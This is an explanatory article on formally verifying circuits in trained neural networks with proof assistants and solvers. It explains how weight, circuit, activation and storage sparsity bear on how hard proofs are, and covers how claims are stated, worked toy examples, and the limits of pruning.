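# Formal verification of neural-network circuits in proof assistants and the role of sparsity

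## Circuits, proof assistants and the meanings of sparsity

Formal verification of neural-network circuits is the attempt to prove mathematical statements about small, identified parts of trained neural networks and have a machine check the proofs. A circuit is the subset of a trained network's parts and connections that carries out one specified behaviour, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. A proof assistant is software for writing formal definitions and theorems and checking every proof by machine; widely used examples are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. The work combines mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside networks, with formal methods, the practice of proving properties of hardware and software. Sparsity, the presence of many zeros, is of interest to both fields because fewer nonzero numbers should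 mean a simpler explanation and a shorter calculation to prove things about, though how far this holds depends on which numbers are zero.

### Networks and transformers

A neural network is a large calculation built from simple steps. Its constants, called weights, are set by training rather than written by hand. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that training adjusts billions of these weights until the model can do a task well.

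The basic step is a layer. It takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b (the biases), and applies an activation function φ to each result:

y = φ(Wx + b)

Before the activation, the i-th output is bᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines a linear layer the same way in Lean. A common activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For example, an output with weights 2 and −1 and no bias gives 2·3 − 4 = 2 on the inputs 3 and 4, and ReLU leaves it unchanged. On the inputs 1 and 4 it gives 2·1 − 4 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0. Without a nonlinear activation between them, stacked layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer.

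Language models are mostly transformers, which arrange such layers in a particular way. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and an embedding table turns each token into a vector. From there on every token has a running vector, the residual stream, and each part of the model reads from it and adds something back. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write block k of a transformer as two additions:

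H′ₖ = Hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(Hₖ₋₁)

Hₖ = H′ₖ + MLPₖ(H′ₖ)

Here H holds the vectors of all the tokens side by side. This picture is simplified, as they acknowledge, and leaves out the normalisation steps in most real models. The attention part moves information between tokens. It has several heads, each of which uses weight matrices to compute a query, a key and a value vector for each token. The head compares one token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and outputs the average of the values, weighted by those shares. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part works on each token separately, with two matrix products and an activation function between them. After the last block, another matrix turns the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction.

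### What a circuit is, and what examples leave open

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) identified a circuit that closes strings in Python code, using a model they had trained to keep most of its weights at zero. A Python string must close with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single quotes. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key, so the last token attends to the opening quote, and the second neuron's output as its value, so the prediction receives the quote type. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

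The usual evidence for a circuit comes from ablation, replacing a component's output with zero or its average to see what depends on it. When Gao and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with its average, the model still did the task. When they ablated the circuit instead and left the rest intact, performance collapsed. These tests measure faithfulness, the degree to which a circuit computes what the full model computes on the same inputs, but they cover only the inputs that researchers tried.

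A series of trials in Somani (2026), *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, shows how much that leaves open. A circuit for choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket was right on all 256 prompts used to select it, but on only 247 of 256 new prompts. Somani then selected a new circuit using all 512 prompts, and it got 255 of another 256 new prompts right. In a third round, a circuit for closing quotes was selected using 768 prompts and got 511 of 512 test prompts right. An earlier pilot had looked exact because its 128 test rows were 16 templates, each repeated eight times.

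Those circuits failed at the task on a few unseen prompts. A circuit can also match its model well while both get the task wrong. Gao and colleagues found a circuit for closing nested lists that tracks nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text so far. An average shrinks as the text grows, so they predicted that a long enough list would make the model fail, and it did. Stray open brackets in a code comment caused the opposite error. No short example would have revealed either fault, so finding them required understanding the mechanism.

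When inputs vary continuously, as pixel brightness does, no list of examples can cover every input. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation graph and ask whether its output stays within a set tolerance of the full model's throughout a region of inputs. In their experiments on image models, circuits that earlier methods had found by sampling became unfaithful to the full model after tiny changes to the input.

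A proof is not always necessary. The domain of a claim is the set of inputs over which it is stated and proved. If the domain has only 128 members, a program can run them all, and Somani concedes that doing so settles whether the answers are right on his smallest tasks. A proof is worth the effort when the domain is too large to enumerate, or infinite.

### How a proof assistant works

A few lines of Lean contain all the ingredients:

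```lean
def relu (x : Int) : Int := max x 0

theorem relu_nonneg (x : Int) : 0 ≤ relu x :=
  le_max_right x 0
```

The first line defines relu x, for an integer x, as the larger of x and 0. The next line states the theorem that relu x is never negative. The last line proves it by citing a lemma from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, that the second of two numbers is never greater than their maximum. The theorem covers every integer, which no amount of testing could do.

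Lean and Rocq both represent a proof as a proof term, written in the same language as the definitions. Every term has a type, and the type of a proof term corresponds to the statement it proves, according to the Rocq Prover manual. Checking a proof therefore means checking a type. This is done by the kernel, the small core program of a proof assistant that accepts or rejects each proof. In the example, the kernel unfolds the definition of relu, which turns the statement into 0 ≤ max x 0, and confirms that the cited lemma has that type. According to *What is the kernel?*, Lean's kernel contains routines for inferring types, computing with definitions and deciding when two expressions are equal by definition.

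People seldom write long proof terms by hand. They use tactics, which are commands that search for a proof and build the term. The kernel then checks that term, so bugs in even a large, complex tactic do not threaten soundness, as the Lean manual states. Soundness therefore depends on the kernel, a much smaller program. The kernel can have bugs too, and *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) calls bugs that would let a false statement through rare but "not entirely non-existent". A second, independent checker can help catch them. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, wrote one that can re-check all of Mathlib, running 20 to 50 per cent slower than the original kernel.

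The kernel does not check whether a statement is worth proving. If a file defines relu wrongly or copies a weight with the wrong sign, Lean will accept a correct proof about the wrong network. The manual therefore tells users to separate the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof, which Lean can settle, from the question of what the theorem means, which people have to judge.

All this is laborious. *Lean-SMT* (Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that mechanising a mathematical proof takes about twenty times as much work as writing the informal version, and it puts the verification of large systems at several person-years.

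### Solvers and network verifiers

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that searches for values satisfying logical and arithmetic constraints, or reports that none exist. To prove a claim, a user asks the solver for a counterexample. For the ReLU theorem, the constraints would be y = max(x, 0) and y < 0, and the solver would report that no integers satisfy both. For a circuit, Somani asks for a prompt in the domain on which the circuit's decision differs from that of a short reference program. If the solver reports that there is none, the circuit as he encoded it makes the same decision as the program on every prompt in the domain.

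A solver's counterexample is easier to trust than its report that none exists, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the circuit on it. The report depends on the solver having searched correctly. Users usually accept it without a kernel check, which adds the whole solver to the trusted base (everything that must be correct for a proved theorem to mean what people take it to mean). In return, the solver does nearly all the work itself. *Automating Bitvector and Finite Field Equivalence Proofs in Lean* (2026) describes SMT solvers as more automated than proof assistants but less expressive.

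Lean can check results found by an external solver. The solver cvc5 can output a record of its reasoning, and the Lean-SMT tool of Mohamed and colleagues rebuilds that record step by step as a Lean proof, which Lean's kernel then checks. Such a record is called a certificate, meaning data from an untrusted program that lets a trusted checker confirm a result without repeating the search. In 2025, Lean-SMT handled about 200 of the more than 662 proof rules in cvc5's format, and users had to prove by hand any step it could not rebuild. The other approach is to program the decision procedure in Lean itself, which may make the search slower.

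Network verifiers are even more specialised. They take a network, a condition on its inputs and a description of unsafe outputs, and look for an input that leads to an unsafe output. Most propagate bounds through the network instead of single numbers. If one input lies between 1 and 2 and another between 0 and 1, then twice the first minus the second lies between 1 and 4, and the next layer starts from that range. These ranges tend to be wider than the true ranges, and they widen from layer to layer, so a verifier may have to split the input region or may end with no answer.

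The organisers of the field's yearly competition generally do not know the right answers in advance, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). A correct result earned a tool 10 points and a wrong one lost it 150. When tools disagreed, the one reporting a violation had to produce a working counterexample or lose the dispute. This rule is sensible, but it would not catch a false "holds" result on which every tool agreed.

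Much of the most closely related work on circuits relies on solvers and verifiers of this kind. Readers can't tell from the word "verified" in a paper's abstract which kind of program did the checking, so each result needs a label that identifies it.

| Work | Object | What did the checking |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Circuits for simple Python tasks | Ordinary code: ablation and tests on examples |
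| Somani | Circuits for quotes and brackets | An SMT solver, with exact rational arithmetic |
| Hadad and colleagues | Circuits in image models | The network verifier α,β-CROWN |
| Ladner and Althoff | Interpretable stand-ins for parts of language models | A network verifier for the bounds; Lean for the paper's own mathematical proofs |

The last row needs two labels because Lean checked general mathematics there, while the numbers about actual models came from a verifier. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) observes that formal guarantees about circuits and models have so far been limited to small models because the techniques are hard to scale. Ladner and Althoff verify GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but only one layer at a time, and they say that their verifiers cannot yet handle the whole model.

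### Four things called sparse

A network is weight-sparse when most of its weights are exactly zero. In the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A zero weight stays zero for every input, so its connection never has any effect. Popular mixture-of-experts models use only part of the network for each token, but they are not weight-sparse because almost all their weights are nonzero.

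A circuit is sparse when it has few edges, and even a densely trained network can contain a sparse circuit. Somani's main result concerns a circuit with three edges in a model of GPT-2's size: from the embedding to the first MLP, from that MLP to one attention head, and from the head to the logits. The circuit for closing strings found by Gao and colleagues has nine edges, but each is a single nonzero weight, whereas each edge in Somani's circuit joins entire components, with all their dense matrices inside. One square matrix at that model's width of 768 holds 589,824 numbers, so edge counts from different papers can't be used to compare how much arithmetic a proof must cover. Weight sparsity does seem to help in finding small circuits. At equal overall performance, Gao and colleagues got circuits about 16 times smaller from their sparse models than from dense ones.

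Activations can also be sparse while a network runs. On a given input, many may be zero even if every weight is nonzero. Ladner and Althoff study replacement networks with very wide hidden layers in which only a few neurons fire on any one input. Attention can be sparse in the same sense. The standard softmax function gives every permitted token a positive share, turning scores of 2 and 0.5 into roughly 0.82 and 0.18. Sparsemax, which Somani uses instead, turns the same scores into exactly 1 and 0. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) cuts attention to about 0.4 per cent of its connections in models of up to 7 billion parameters without raising the training loss, and the resulting circuits for particular tasks have up to 100 times fewer edges. However, an activation that is zero on one prompt may be nonzero on the next, so before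 dropping its term from a proof, one must show that it is zero throughout the domain or split the domain into cases.

Last comes storage, which is a fact about files and definitions and has nothing to do with how the network behaves. Take this matrix:

```
 0  0  5
 0  0  0
-2  0  0
```

Dense storage lists every entry of the 3×3 matrix, including zeros, so it takes nine numbers. Sparse storage lists only the nonzero entries with their positions, here "row 1, column 3, value 5" and "row 3, column 1, value −2", so it takes six. The matrix is equally sparse in both formats. If every zero were replaced by a 1, dense storage would still take nine numbers, but sparse storage would take 27, three for each entry. With this simple scheme, sparse storage is shorter only if fewer than a third of the entries are nonzero. Other schemes record positions more compactly, but for a matrix without zeros,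 any record of positions just takes extra space.

Both forms describe the same function, which sends (x₁, x₂, x₃) to (5x₃, 0, −2x₁), so the choice of form doesn't affect whether a statement about that function is true. It does affect the amount of computation. Evaluating the dense form directly takes nine multiplications, seven of them by zero, while the sparse form takes two. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with 1 in 1,000 entries nonzero, the dense form takes a million multiplications and the sparse form takes a thousand.

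## Stating the claim and the inputs it covers

The claim "this circuit closes quotes" is too vague to prove because it doesn't specify which texts count, what the right output is or what happens to the rest of the model. A precise version is much narrower. In Gao and colleagues' task, the string opens with a token that joins a parenthesis to a quotation mark, either `("` or `('`, and the model has to choose between the closing tokens `")` and `')`. They chose these tokens because a bare quotation mark can be split or merged with its neighbours in various ways. So the claim they tested doesn't cover a string that follows an equals sign, for example.

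### A toy circuit and its claim

Here is an invented circuit, small enough to check by hand. It takes four inputs, s, d, a and b, each 0 or 1. The input s is 1 if the string opened with a single quote, and d is 1 if it opened with a double quote. The inputs a and b stand for features of the text that should not affect the output. Exactly one of s and d is 1, so there are 8 possible inputs to the circuit.

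The first layer is a 4×4 matrix with only two nonzero entries, 3/4 at row 1, column 1 and 1/2 at row 2, column 2. ReLU follows, and then the output row (1, −5/4, 0, 0). When s is 1, the output is 3/4. When d is 1, it is −5/4 · 1/2 = −5/8. A positive output means "close with a single quote" and anything else means "close with a double quote". The claim is that the output is positive exactly when s = 1. In Lean-like notation:

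```lean
def W1 : Fin 4 → Fin 4 → ℚ :=
  ![![3/4, 0, 0, 0],
    ![0, 1/2, 0, 0],
    ![0, 0, 0, 0],
    ![0, 0, 0, 0]]

def w2 : Fin 4 → ℚ := ![1, -5/4, 0, 0]

def relu (x : ℚ) : ℚ := max x 0

def out (x : Fin 4 → ℚ) : ℚ :=
  ∑ i, w2 i * relu (∑ j, W1 i j * x j)

def bit (p : Bool) : ℚ := if p then 1 else 0

def ClosesQuotes : Prop :=
  ∀ s d a b : Bool, s ≠ d →
    (0 < out ![bit s, bit d, bit a, bit b] ↔ s = true)
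```

ℚ is the set of rational numbers, and bit turns true and false into 1 and 0. The last definition is only a statement that still needs a proof. It contains the domain (s ≠ d), the output comparison (0 < out) and the correct answer (s = true). The zeros in W1 and w2 encode what happened to the deleted parts of the imaginary larger model, so that assumption is harder to spot.

### The choices behind a claim

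A domain can be a list of inputs or a rule that defines them. Somani uses lists, including one of 1,280 prompts for his largest result, and he records a hash (a digital fingerprint) of that list so that any later change can be detected. The toy's domain is a rule that allows 8 inputs. Rules about real text allow far more. The vocabulary in Gao and colleagues' models has 2,048 tokens, so there are about 10⁶⁶ possible texts of 20 tokens, and even a rule that excludes nearly all of them can leave too many to run.

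Hadad and colleagues build their continuous domains from balls around chosen images, each containing every image within a distance ε of its centre. For text, Ladner and Althoff take the embeddings of each word's synonyms, fill in the space between them, and combine the resulting regions across the sentence. The combined region covers every combination of synonyms without listing them, but it also includes points that are not the embedding of any word, so a proof may fail because of an input that no sentence could produce.

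The next choice is what to compare. Somani compares decisions. For a set T of candidate tokens, let Fₜ(x) be the logit that a model or circuit F gives token t on input x, and define

dec(F, x) = the t in T with the largest Fₜ(x)

For quote closing, T has two members, and out in the toy represents the single quote's logit minus the double quote's. Ladner and Althoff compare output values instead of decisions. They call a replacement for part of a model δ-equivalent to the original if, for every input in the domain, the two outputs differ by at most δ in each coordinate. They verified a δ below 1 for one replacement at layer 1 of GPT-2 and, for scale, observed that the same input changes moved the model's own residual stream by similar amounts. Comparing decisions doesn't require a reference scale, but it discards everything except which candidate ranked first.

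The correct answer can come from a short reference program P or from the full model M. These give different theorems:

dec(C, x) = P(x) for every x in D

dec(C, x) = dec(M, x) for every x in D

Here C is the circuit and D is the domain. The first theorem is about correctness and the second is about faithfulness. Together they imply that M agrees with P throughout D, which is what a user of the model wants to know. But proving the second theorem requires reasoning about all of M, so a small circuit makes only the first easy to prove.

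A plausible reference program can describe its circuit incorrectly. Somani fitted one to a quote-tracking circuit, and the two agreed on every example in the dataset. The solver then found that they disagreed on the three-token input `!"!`, where the circuit output a single quote and the program output a double quote. The program's answer looks right for Python, but the program still failed as a description of that circuit.

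Deleted parts also need values. Somani sets them to zero, which keeps the definitions short, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is arbitrary, since there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for a component. Gao and colleagues instead use averages from the training data, a method called mean ablation. If a deleted node's average is 0.3 and a later unit reads the node with weight 2, the formal definition needs an extra constant of 0.6, which can go into that unit's bias. Mean ablation therefore need not add connections to the definition, but it does add numbers that someone has to compute from data and copy correctly.

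The choice of ablation method can change the result. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-tested a well-known circuit for identifying indirect objects. Replacing deleted parts with values from other prompts gave consistently lower scores than replacing them with averages, and deleting edges instead of nodes also changed the scores. The paper concludes that the algorithm a circuit must carry out depends on the ablation method. Two theorems about the same circuit that use different ablations are therefore about different functions.

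A theorem can also make a much stronger claim by covering a range of values for the deleted parts. Hadad and colleagues require the circuit to stay within a tolerance of the model for every set of values that the deleted parts can take as the input varies over a continuous region. Gao and colleagues tried a similar test, in which a deleted node could take any value it had taken on the training data, and found it much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

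### Four properties of a circuit

Somani defines four properties. In the formulas, ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", E is the set of the circuit's edges, and C∖e is the circuit with edge e set to zero.

**Projected functional equivalence** is the agreement with a reference program described above:

∀x ∈ D: dec(C, x) = P(x)

For the toy circuit, this claim is ClosesQuotes, and the two output values show that it holds. The claim doesn't cover tokens outside T, inputs outside D, or the size of the lead, so a lead of a millionth counts as much as a lead of ten. A circuit can also get the same answers as P by a completely different method.

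**Edge necessity** requires that removing any one edge changes at least one decision:

∀e ∈ E, ∃x ∈ D: dec(C, x) ≠ dec(C∖e, x)

The toy circuit fails this test. Its four edges are its nonzero weights. Removing the 3/4 or the 1 drops the output for s = 1 to zero and changes the decision. Removing the 1/2 or the −5/4 makes the output for d = 1 zero, which still means "double quote". Half the edges are unnecessary for the decision, although they keep the double-quote outputs away from the boundary.

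A circuit can pass the test without being as small as possible. Hadad and colleagues give an example using exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Their circuit uses XOR to combine three parts that output x₂, x₁ and x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the result is x₂. Removing any one part gives a wrong function, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves a correct circuit with a single part. They call the three-part circuit "locally minimal" and reserve "cardinally minimal" for a circuit with the fewest parts possible. Once equivalence to P holds, Somani's edge necessity amounts to local minimality, counted in edges. Edge necessity applies only inside the circuit, so the full model may have another route to the same answer, as Somani found in his GPT-2-sized model.

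**Task-relevant invariance** needs a relation R between inputs that differ only in ways that shouldn't matter, such as two prompts with the same opening quote around different text:

∀x, x′ ∈ D: R(x, x′) ⇒ dec(C, x) = dec(C, x′)

In the toy example, R can relate inputs with the same s and d but different a and b. Invariance holds because a and b are multiplied only by zero weights, so weight sparsity makes the proof almost trivial. Invariance does not establish correctness, since a circuit that always answers "single" satisfies it for any R. If the circuit has already been proved equivalent to P, and P ignores the differences R allows, then proving invariance adds nothing. Invariance is more useful when nobody has a good reference program but everyone agrees on which input differences should not affect the output.

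**Final-residual robustness** is about small changes to the last vector in the residual stream, just before the model turns it into logits. If r(x) is that vector in the circuit and G(r) is the decision that the output layer makes from it, then

∀x ∈ D, ∀η with ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε: G(r(x) + η) = G(r(x))

The norm ‖η‖∞ is the largest absolute value in η, so all coordinates may change at once, each by up to ε in either direction. There are infinitely many such changes even when D is a short list, so the claim can't be proved by checking each one. The changes are to an internal vector, not to the text. Changing one word may move that vector by more than ε, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. Robustness also doesn't imply correctness, because a wrong decision can stay the same under every allowed change.

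### How far the final vector can move

When the output layer is affine, there is an exact formula for the largest safe ε. Each token t has an output vector uₜ and a constant bₜ, and its logit is

ℓₜ(r) = uₜ · r + bₜ

Suppose the circuit chooses token y. Its margin over another candidate t is m = ℓᵧ(r) − ℓₜ(r). After the vector moves by η, the constants cancel and the new margin is

m + (uᵧ − uₜ) · η

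The worst η lowers every term of that dot product as far as it can. Where a coordinate of uᵧ − uₜ is positive, it takes −ε, and where the coordinate is negative, it takes +ε. The total loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, which is the L1 norm ‖uᵧ − uₜ‖₁. No other η within the limit can do worse, so the decision survives every change of size ε exactly when m > ε‖uᵧ − uₜ‖₁ for every competitor t, if a tie counts as a failure. The robustness radius is therefore

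ρ(x) = the smallest value, over all t ≠ y in T, of m / ‖uᵧ − uₜ‖₁

In the toy example, the vector r after ReLU is either (3/4, 0, 0, 0) or (0, 1/2, 0, 0). The difference between the output vectors is (1, −5/4, 0, 0) up to sign, with an L1 norm of 9/4. Dividing the margins, 3/4 and 5/8, by this norm gives radii of 1/3 and 5/18. The smaller, 5/18 (about 0.28), is the radius for the whole domain. It is exact because raising the first coordinate of (0, 1/2, 0, 0) by 5/18 and lowering the second by the same amount brings the margin to 5/18 − 5/4 · 4/18 = 0, which is on the boundary.

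Edges that failed the necessity test can still affect the radius. Deleting the −5/4 leaves all eight decisions unchanged but reduces both the margin for double quotes and the radius to zero. Sparsity therefore helps robustness only in part. A coordinate where uᵧ and uₜ agree adds nothing to the denominator, but deleting a weight may also reduce the margin. In wide models the denominator can be large. If two output vectors differ by 0.1 in each of 768 coordinates, a margin of 1 gives a radius of only 0.013.

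The derivation also assumes there is no normalisation step between r and the logits, because dividing by a quantity that depends on r would make the logits nonlinear in r.

### Averages instead of every input

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a different kind of statement. They take a probability distribution over inputs and a score f, and look for a number b such that

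E[f(l, M(x))] ≥ b

where l is the correct label for x and E is the average over the distribution. With f equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this is a lower bound on accuracy. On 1,280 equally likely prompts, a bound of 0.99 allows up to 12 mistakes without identifying which prompts they are on. Only a bound above 1 − 1/1,280, about 0.9992, would rule out mistakes altogether.

The weaker statement, a bound on average accuracy, may still be true and provable when a single wrong answer makes an "every input" claim false. The small transformers in that paper, trained to pick the largest of several numbers, were right about 99.92 per cent of the time on average. For a model like that, an accuracy bound is the appropriate theorem, unless someone can describe the inputs the model gets wrong and exclude them from the domain. A bound can also be true but uninformative. Accuracy is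 always at least 0, so "accuracy ≥ 0" has a trivial proof, which Gross and colleagues use as the extreme case of a proof that is short and useless.

Averaged faithfulness scores, which are common in circuit research, are weaker still. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) divides the circuit's average improvement over a fully ablated model by the full model's average improvement, so a perfect circuit scores 1. Suppose the measure is the right token's margin, and the full model has a margin of 2 on each of two prompts while the fully ablated model has 0 on both. A circuit with margins of −1 and 5 also scores 4/4 = 1, even though it gets the first prompt wrong.

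### True claims that are worth nothing

A claim about every input is automatically true if there are no inputs. Suppose someone adds a condition to ClosesQuotes that s and d are both true, mistakenly writing "and" instead of "or". No input can satisfy both this condition and s ≠ d, so Lean would accept a proof of the claim for any weights.

Errors like this appear in published work. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a competition problem about a repeating sequence with a given minimal period. The Lean version required, in effect, that the sequence not have period 0. But every sequence has period 0, because shifting it by zero places leaves it unchanged. No sequence met the conditions, and an AI prover used the contradiction to prove the theorem. The kernel correctly accepted the proof, because anything follows from a contradiction.

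The simplest protection is to prove that the domain has a member. For the toy example, the input with s true and the rest false is enough. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) adds a test that replaces a finished proof's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and checks whether the same proof still compiles. If it does, the proof doesn't depend on its conclusion, probably because the assumptions contradict each other. Neither test would catch an unbalanced domain. For example, if every prompt opens with a single quote, a circuit that always answers "single" is correct on all of them. Somani's 1,280 prompts avoid this problem because they contain 640 of each kind.

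A reference program can also be a copy of the circuit. If P(x) is defined as dec(C, x), equivalence is true by definition, and someone could prove it in one line without learning anything about quotation marks. A less obvious copy is a program written by studying the circuit. A program that averages brackets in the same way as Gao and colleagues' nested-list circuit would always agree with the circuit, including on the long lists the circuit gets wrong. Proving the two equivalent would help explain the circuit but would not be evidence that it closes brackets correctly. A proof of correctness needs a P that comes from the task and that a person can read and agree is right.

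The output comparison can be too narrow as well. If T contains only one token, every circuit selects it. Even with both quotes in T, suppose the logits are 1 for a single quote, 0.5 for a double quote and 6 for a newline. The comparison within T correctly selects the single quote, but its softmax probability is below 1 per cent. Comparing the correct token against the whole vocabulary would fix this, but in a model with 2,048 tokens it would take 2,047 comparisons per input instead of one. It may also need a larger circuit, since pruning only for the choice between two quotes can remove the connections that keep the logits of other tokens low.

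Ladner and Althoff give a similar warning about comparing internal features. If a stand-in network has biases so large that the same features are active on every input, its active features before and after a change to the text always overlap perfectly, whatever the original model does. They therefore also bound the difference between the stand-in's output and the original's.

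## Obtaining a circuit small enough to verify

A circuit's formal definition must include every operation, and a proof about all inputs must account for each operation. Most behaviours of ordinary networks involve too many operations for that. Researchers have obtained small circuits by training models with few weights from the start, pruning existing models, and searching with tools that guarantee some property of the result. However, a small circuit may not compute what the model computes, or may be correct on nearly every input but not all.

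### Training a model with few weights

Gao and colleagues trained sparse transformers by setting the smallest weights to zero after each step of AdamW, a standard optimiser that adjusts every weight slightly. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its entries, chosen by largest absolute value. A zeroed weight can return if a later step makes its absolute value larger than that of a kept weight. The model starts dense, and the fraction kept shrinks over the first half of training. Each neuron keeps at least four nonzero weights, which reduces the number of neurons that go dead.

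One part of the model stays dense, a table with a score for every pair of current and next tokens. The model adds these scores to its logits so that the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs. With 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. A formal definition of the whole model would need all of them, but a claim about two closing quotes needs only two columns, or 4,096 numbers. The model also keeps only the largest quarter of the activations at many points. The input determines which activations are kept, so a proof has to account for that selection.

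At a fixed total size, a model with fewer nonzero weights has smaller circuits but predicts text less well. Making the model wider while holding the number of nonzero weights constant shrinks the circuits and improves prediction. Sparse models still need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of this gap comes from hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second in the units built for dense blocks of numbers and about 60 trillion elsewhere, and models with scattered zeros usually can't use the faster units. Proof assistants don't use those units, so this limitation slows training but not verification.

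Gao and colleagues have not scaled their models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. When they announced the work, they thought it unlikely that anyone would ever train frontier models directly this way. They aim to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3.

They also tried linking a sparse model to an existing dense one through "bridges", trained maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quote. This suggests the two models work in similar ways. But the bridges match activations only approximately, so a theorem about the sparse model would not carry over to the dense one without a proved bound on the mismatch.

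### Pruning down to one task

A sparse model still contains the machinery for everything it does. To isolate one task, Gao and colleagues attach an on/off switch to every node, meaning every neuron, attention channel, and read from or write to a residual channel. Switching a node off freezes it at its average over the training data. The same switches apply to every prompt and every token. A program then looks for settings that minimise

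task loss + λ · (number of nodes switched on)

where λ sets the price of a node. An on/off switch has no useful gradient, so the program borrows the gradient of a smooth curve in its place. After that, it searches for the number of nodes that just reaches a target loss, normally 0.15.

That target, an average loss of 0.15, does not guarantee correct decisions. The loss on one prompt is −ln p, where p is the probability of the right token. If the circuit prefers the wrong candidate, p is at most 1/2 and the loss is at least ln 2, about 0.69. A circuit could therefore average 0.15 while answering about a fifth of the prompts wrong, if it were almost certain of the right token on the rest. The quote circuit does far better, since Gao and colleagues describe its performance as near perfect, but proving a claim about every input still requires checking the decisions separately.

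Pruned circuits also contain numbers that are not in the checkpoint, the file that stores the trained weights. These include the frozen averages and a scale and shift that the procedure fits for the final logits. Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether fitting the scale and shift is principled in general. A shift that differs between the two candidates can change the decision, so it belongs in the formal definition.

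Gao and colleagues then spent about a researcher-day on each of three circuits, removing leftover nodes by hand and checking what the rest did. The quote circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. The bracket circuit has many more edges. Its six channels have 283, and another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which the simplified drawing leaves out, have 1,217 more. To shorten the circuit, they deleted an attention layer that seemed only to amplify an earlier layer's signal, and rescaled that signal to compensate. This may be harmless, but a theorem about the edited circuit would not necessarily hold for the original.

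### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

An independent replication, published informally, tested whether such circuits reflect what the model does. Its author trained weight-sparse models on simple English stories and pruned them for three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence about two people, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on both pronoun tasks, consistent with the main result. On the question-mark task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller.

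The author then changed the first task so that the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, which no sensible model of English would predict. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05. The genuine task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, but 30 is still very few. Earlier work on images had similarly found masks that made networks with random weights perform well.

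The circuits for genuine tasks had problems too. One attention head attended strongly from the last token to the name in the full model, but equally to every token in the pruned circuit. It still worked there only because the surviving value channels responded almost only to names. In another circuit, a node that was positive on male names in the full model became negative on female names after pruning. Reading the algorithm off these circuits would therefore give a wrong account of the full model.

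The pruned circuits failed most clearly on new inputs. In the two-person task, the pronoun should match the first name, but every prompt used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by using either the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. The author ran pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. When both names had the same gender, many of the circuits from those 77 runs gave the right pronoun almost no probability. The full model gave it 81 per cent on average, so it could not have been using the rule those circuits had learned.

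Normalisation explains part of this. Pruning shrinks the vector in the residual stream, and the final normalisation scales it back up, which magnifies the few contributions that remain. Fixing the scaling at the full model's values made circuits much larger at the same loss. These circuits generalised better to same-gender prompts in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so fixing the scaling does not fully solve the problem.

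Gao and colleagues anticipated some of this criticism. They concede that mean ablation is an imperfect test, but argue that pushing a model into unnatural states should hurt its performance much more often than help it. This argument is reasonable for a circuit chosen in advance, but pruning searches an enormous number of possible deletions for the ones that keep the loss low, so it can find the rare cases where an unnatural state helps. A researcher who replied to the replication had seen the same effect elsewhere, and suspected that a search can delete important components whose effects happen to cancel. The proposed remedy was to delete random subsets of the supposedly irrelevant parts, or subsets chosen by an adversary. The adversary would have to choose one subset for a whole batch of prompts, so that it could not exploit noise on any single prompt.

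The replication does not settle the matter for the published Python circuits. Most of its tests used zero ablation, which usually gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation that Gao and colleagues use. Its author later thought that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would then have needed about 100 nodes. The criticism also concerns pruning and leaves open whether weight-sparse training is worthwhile.

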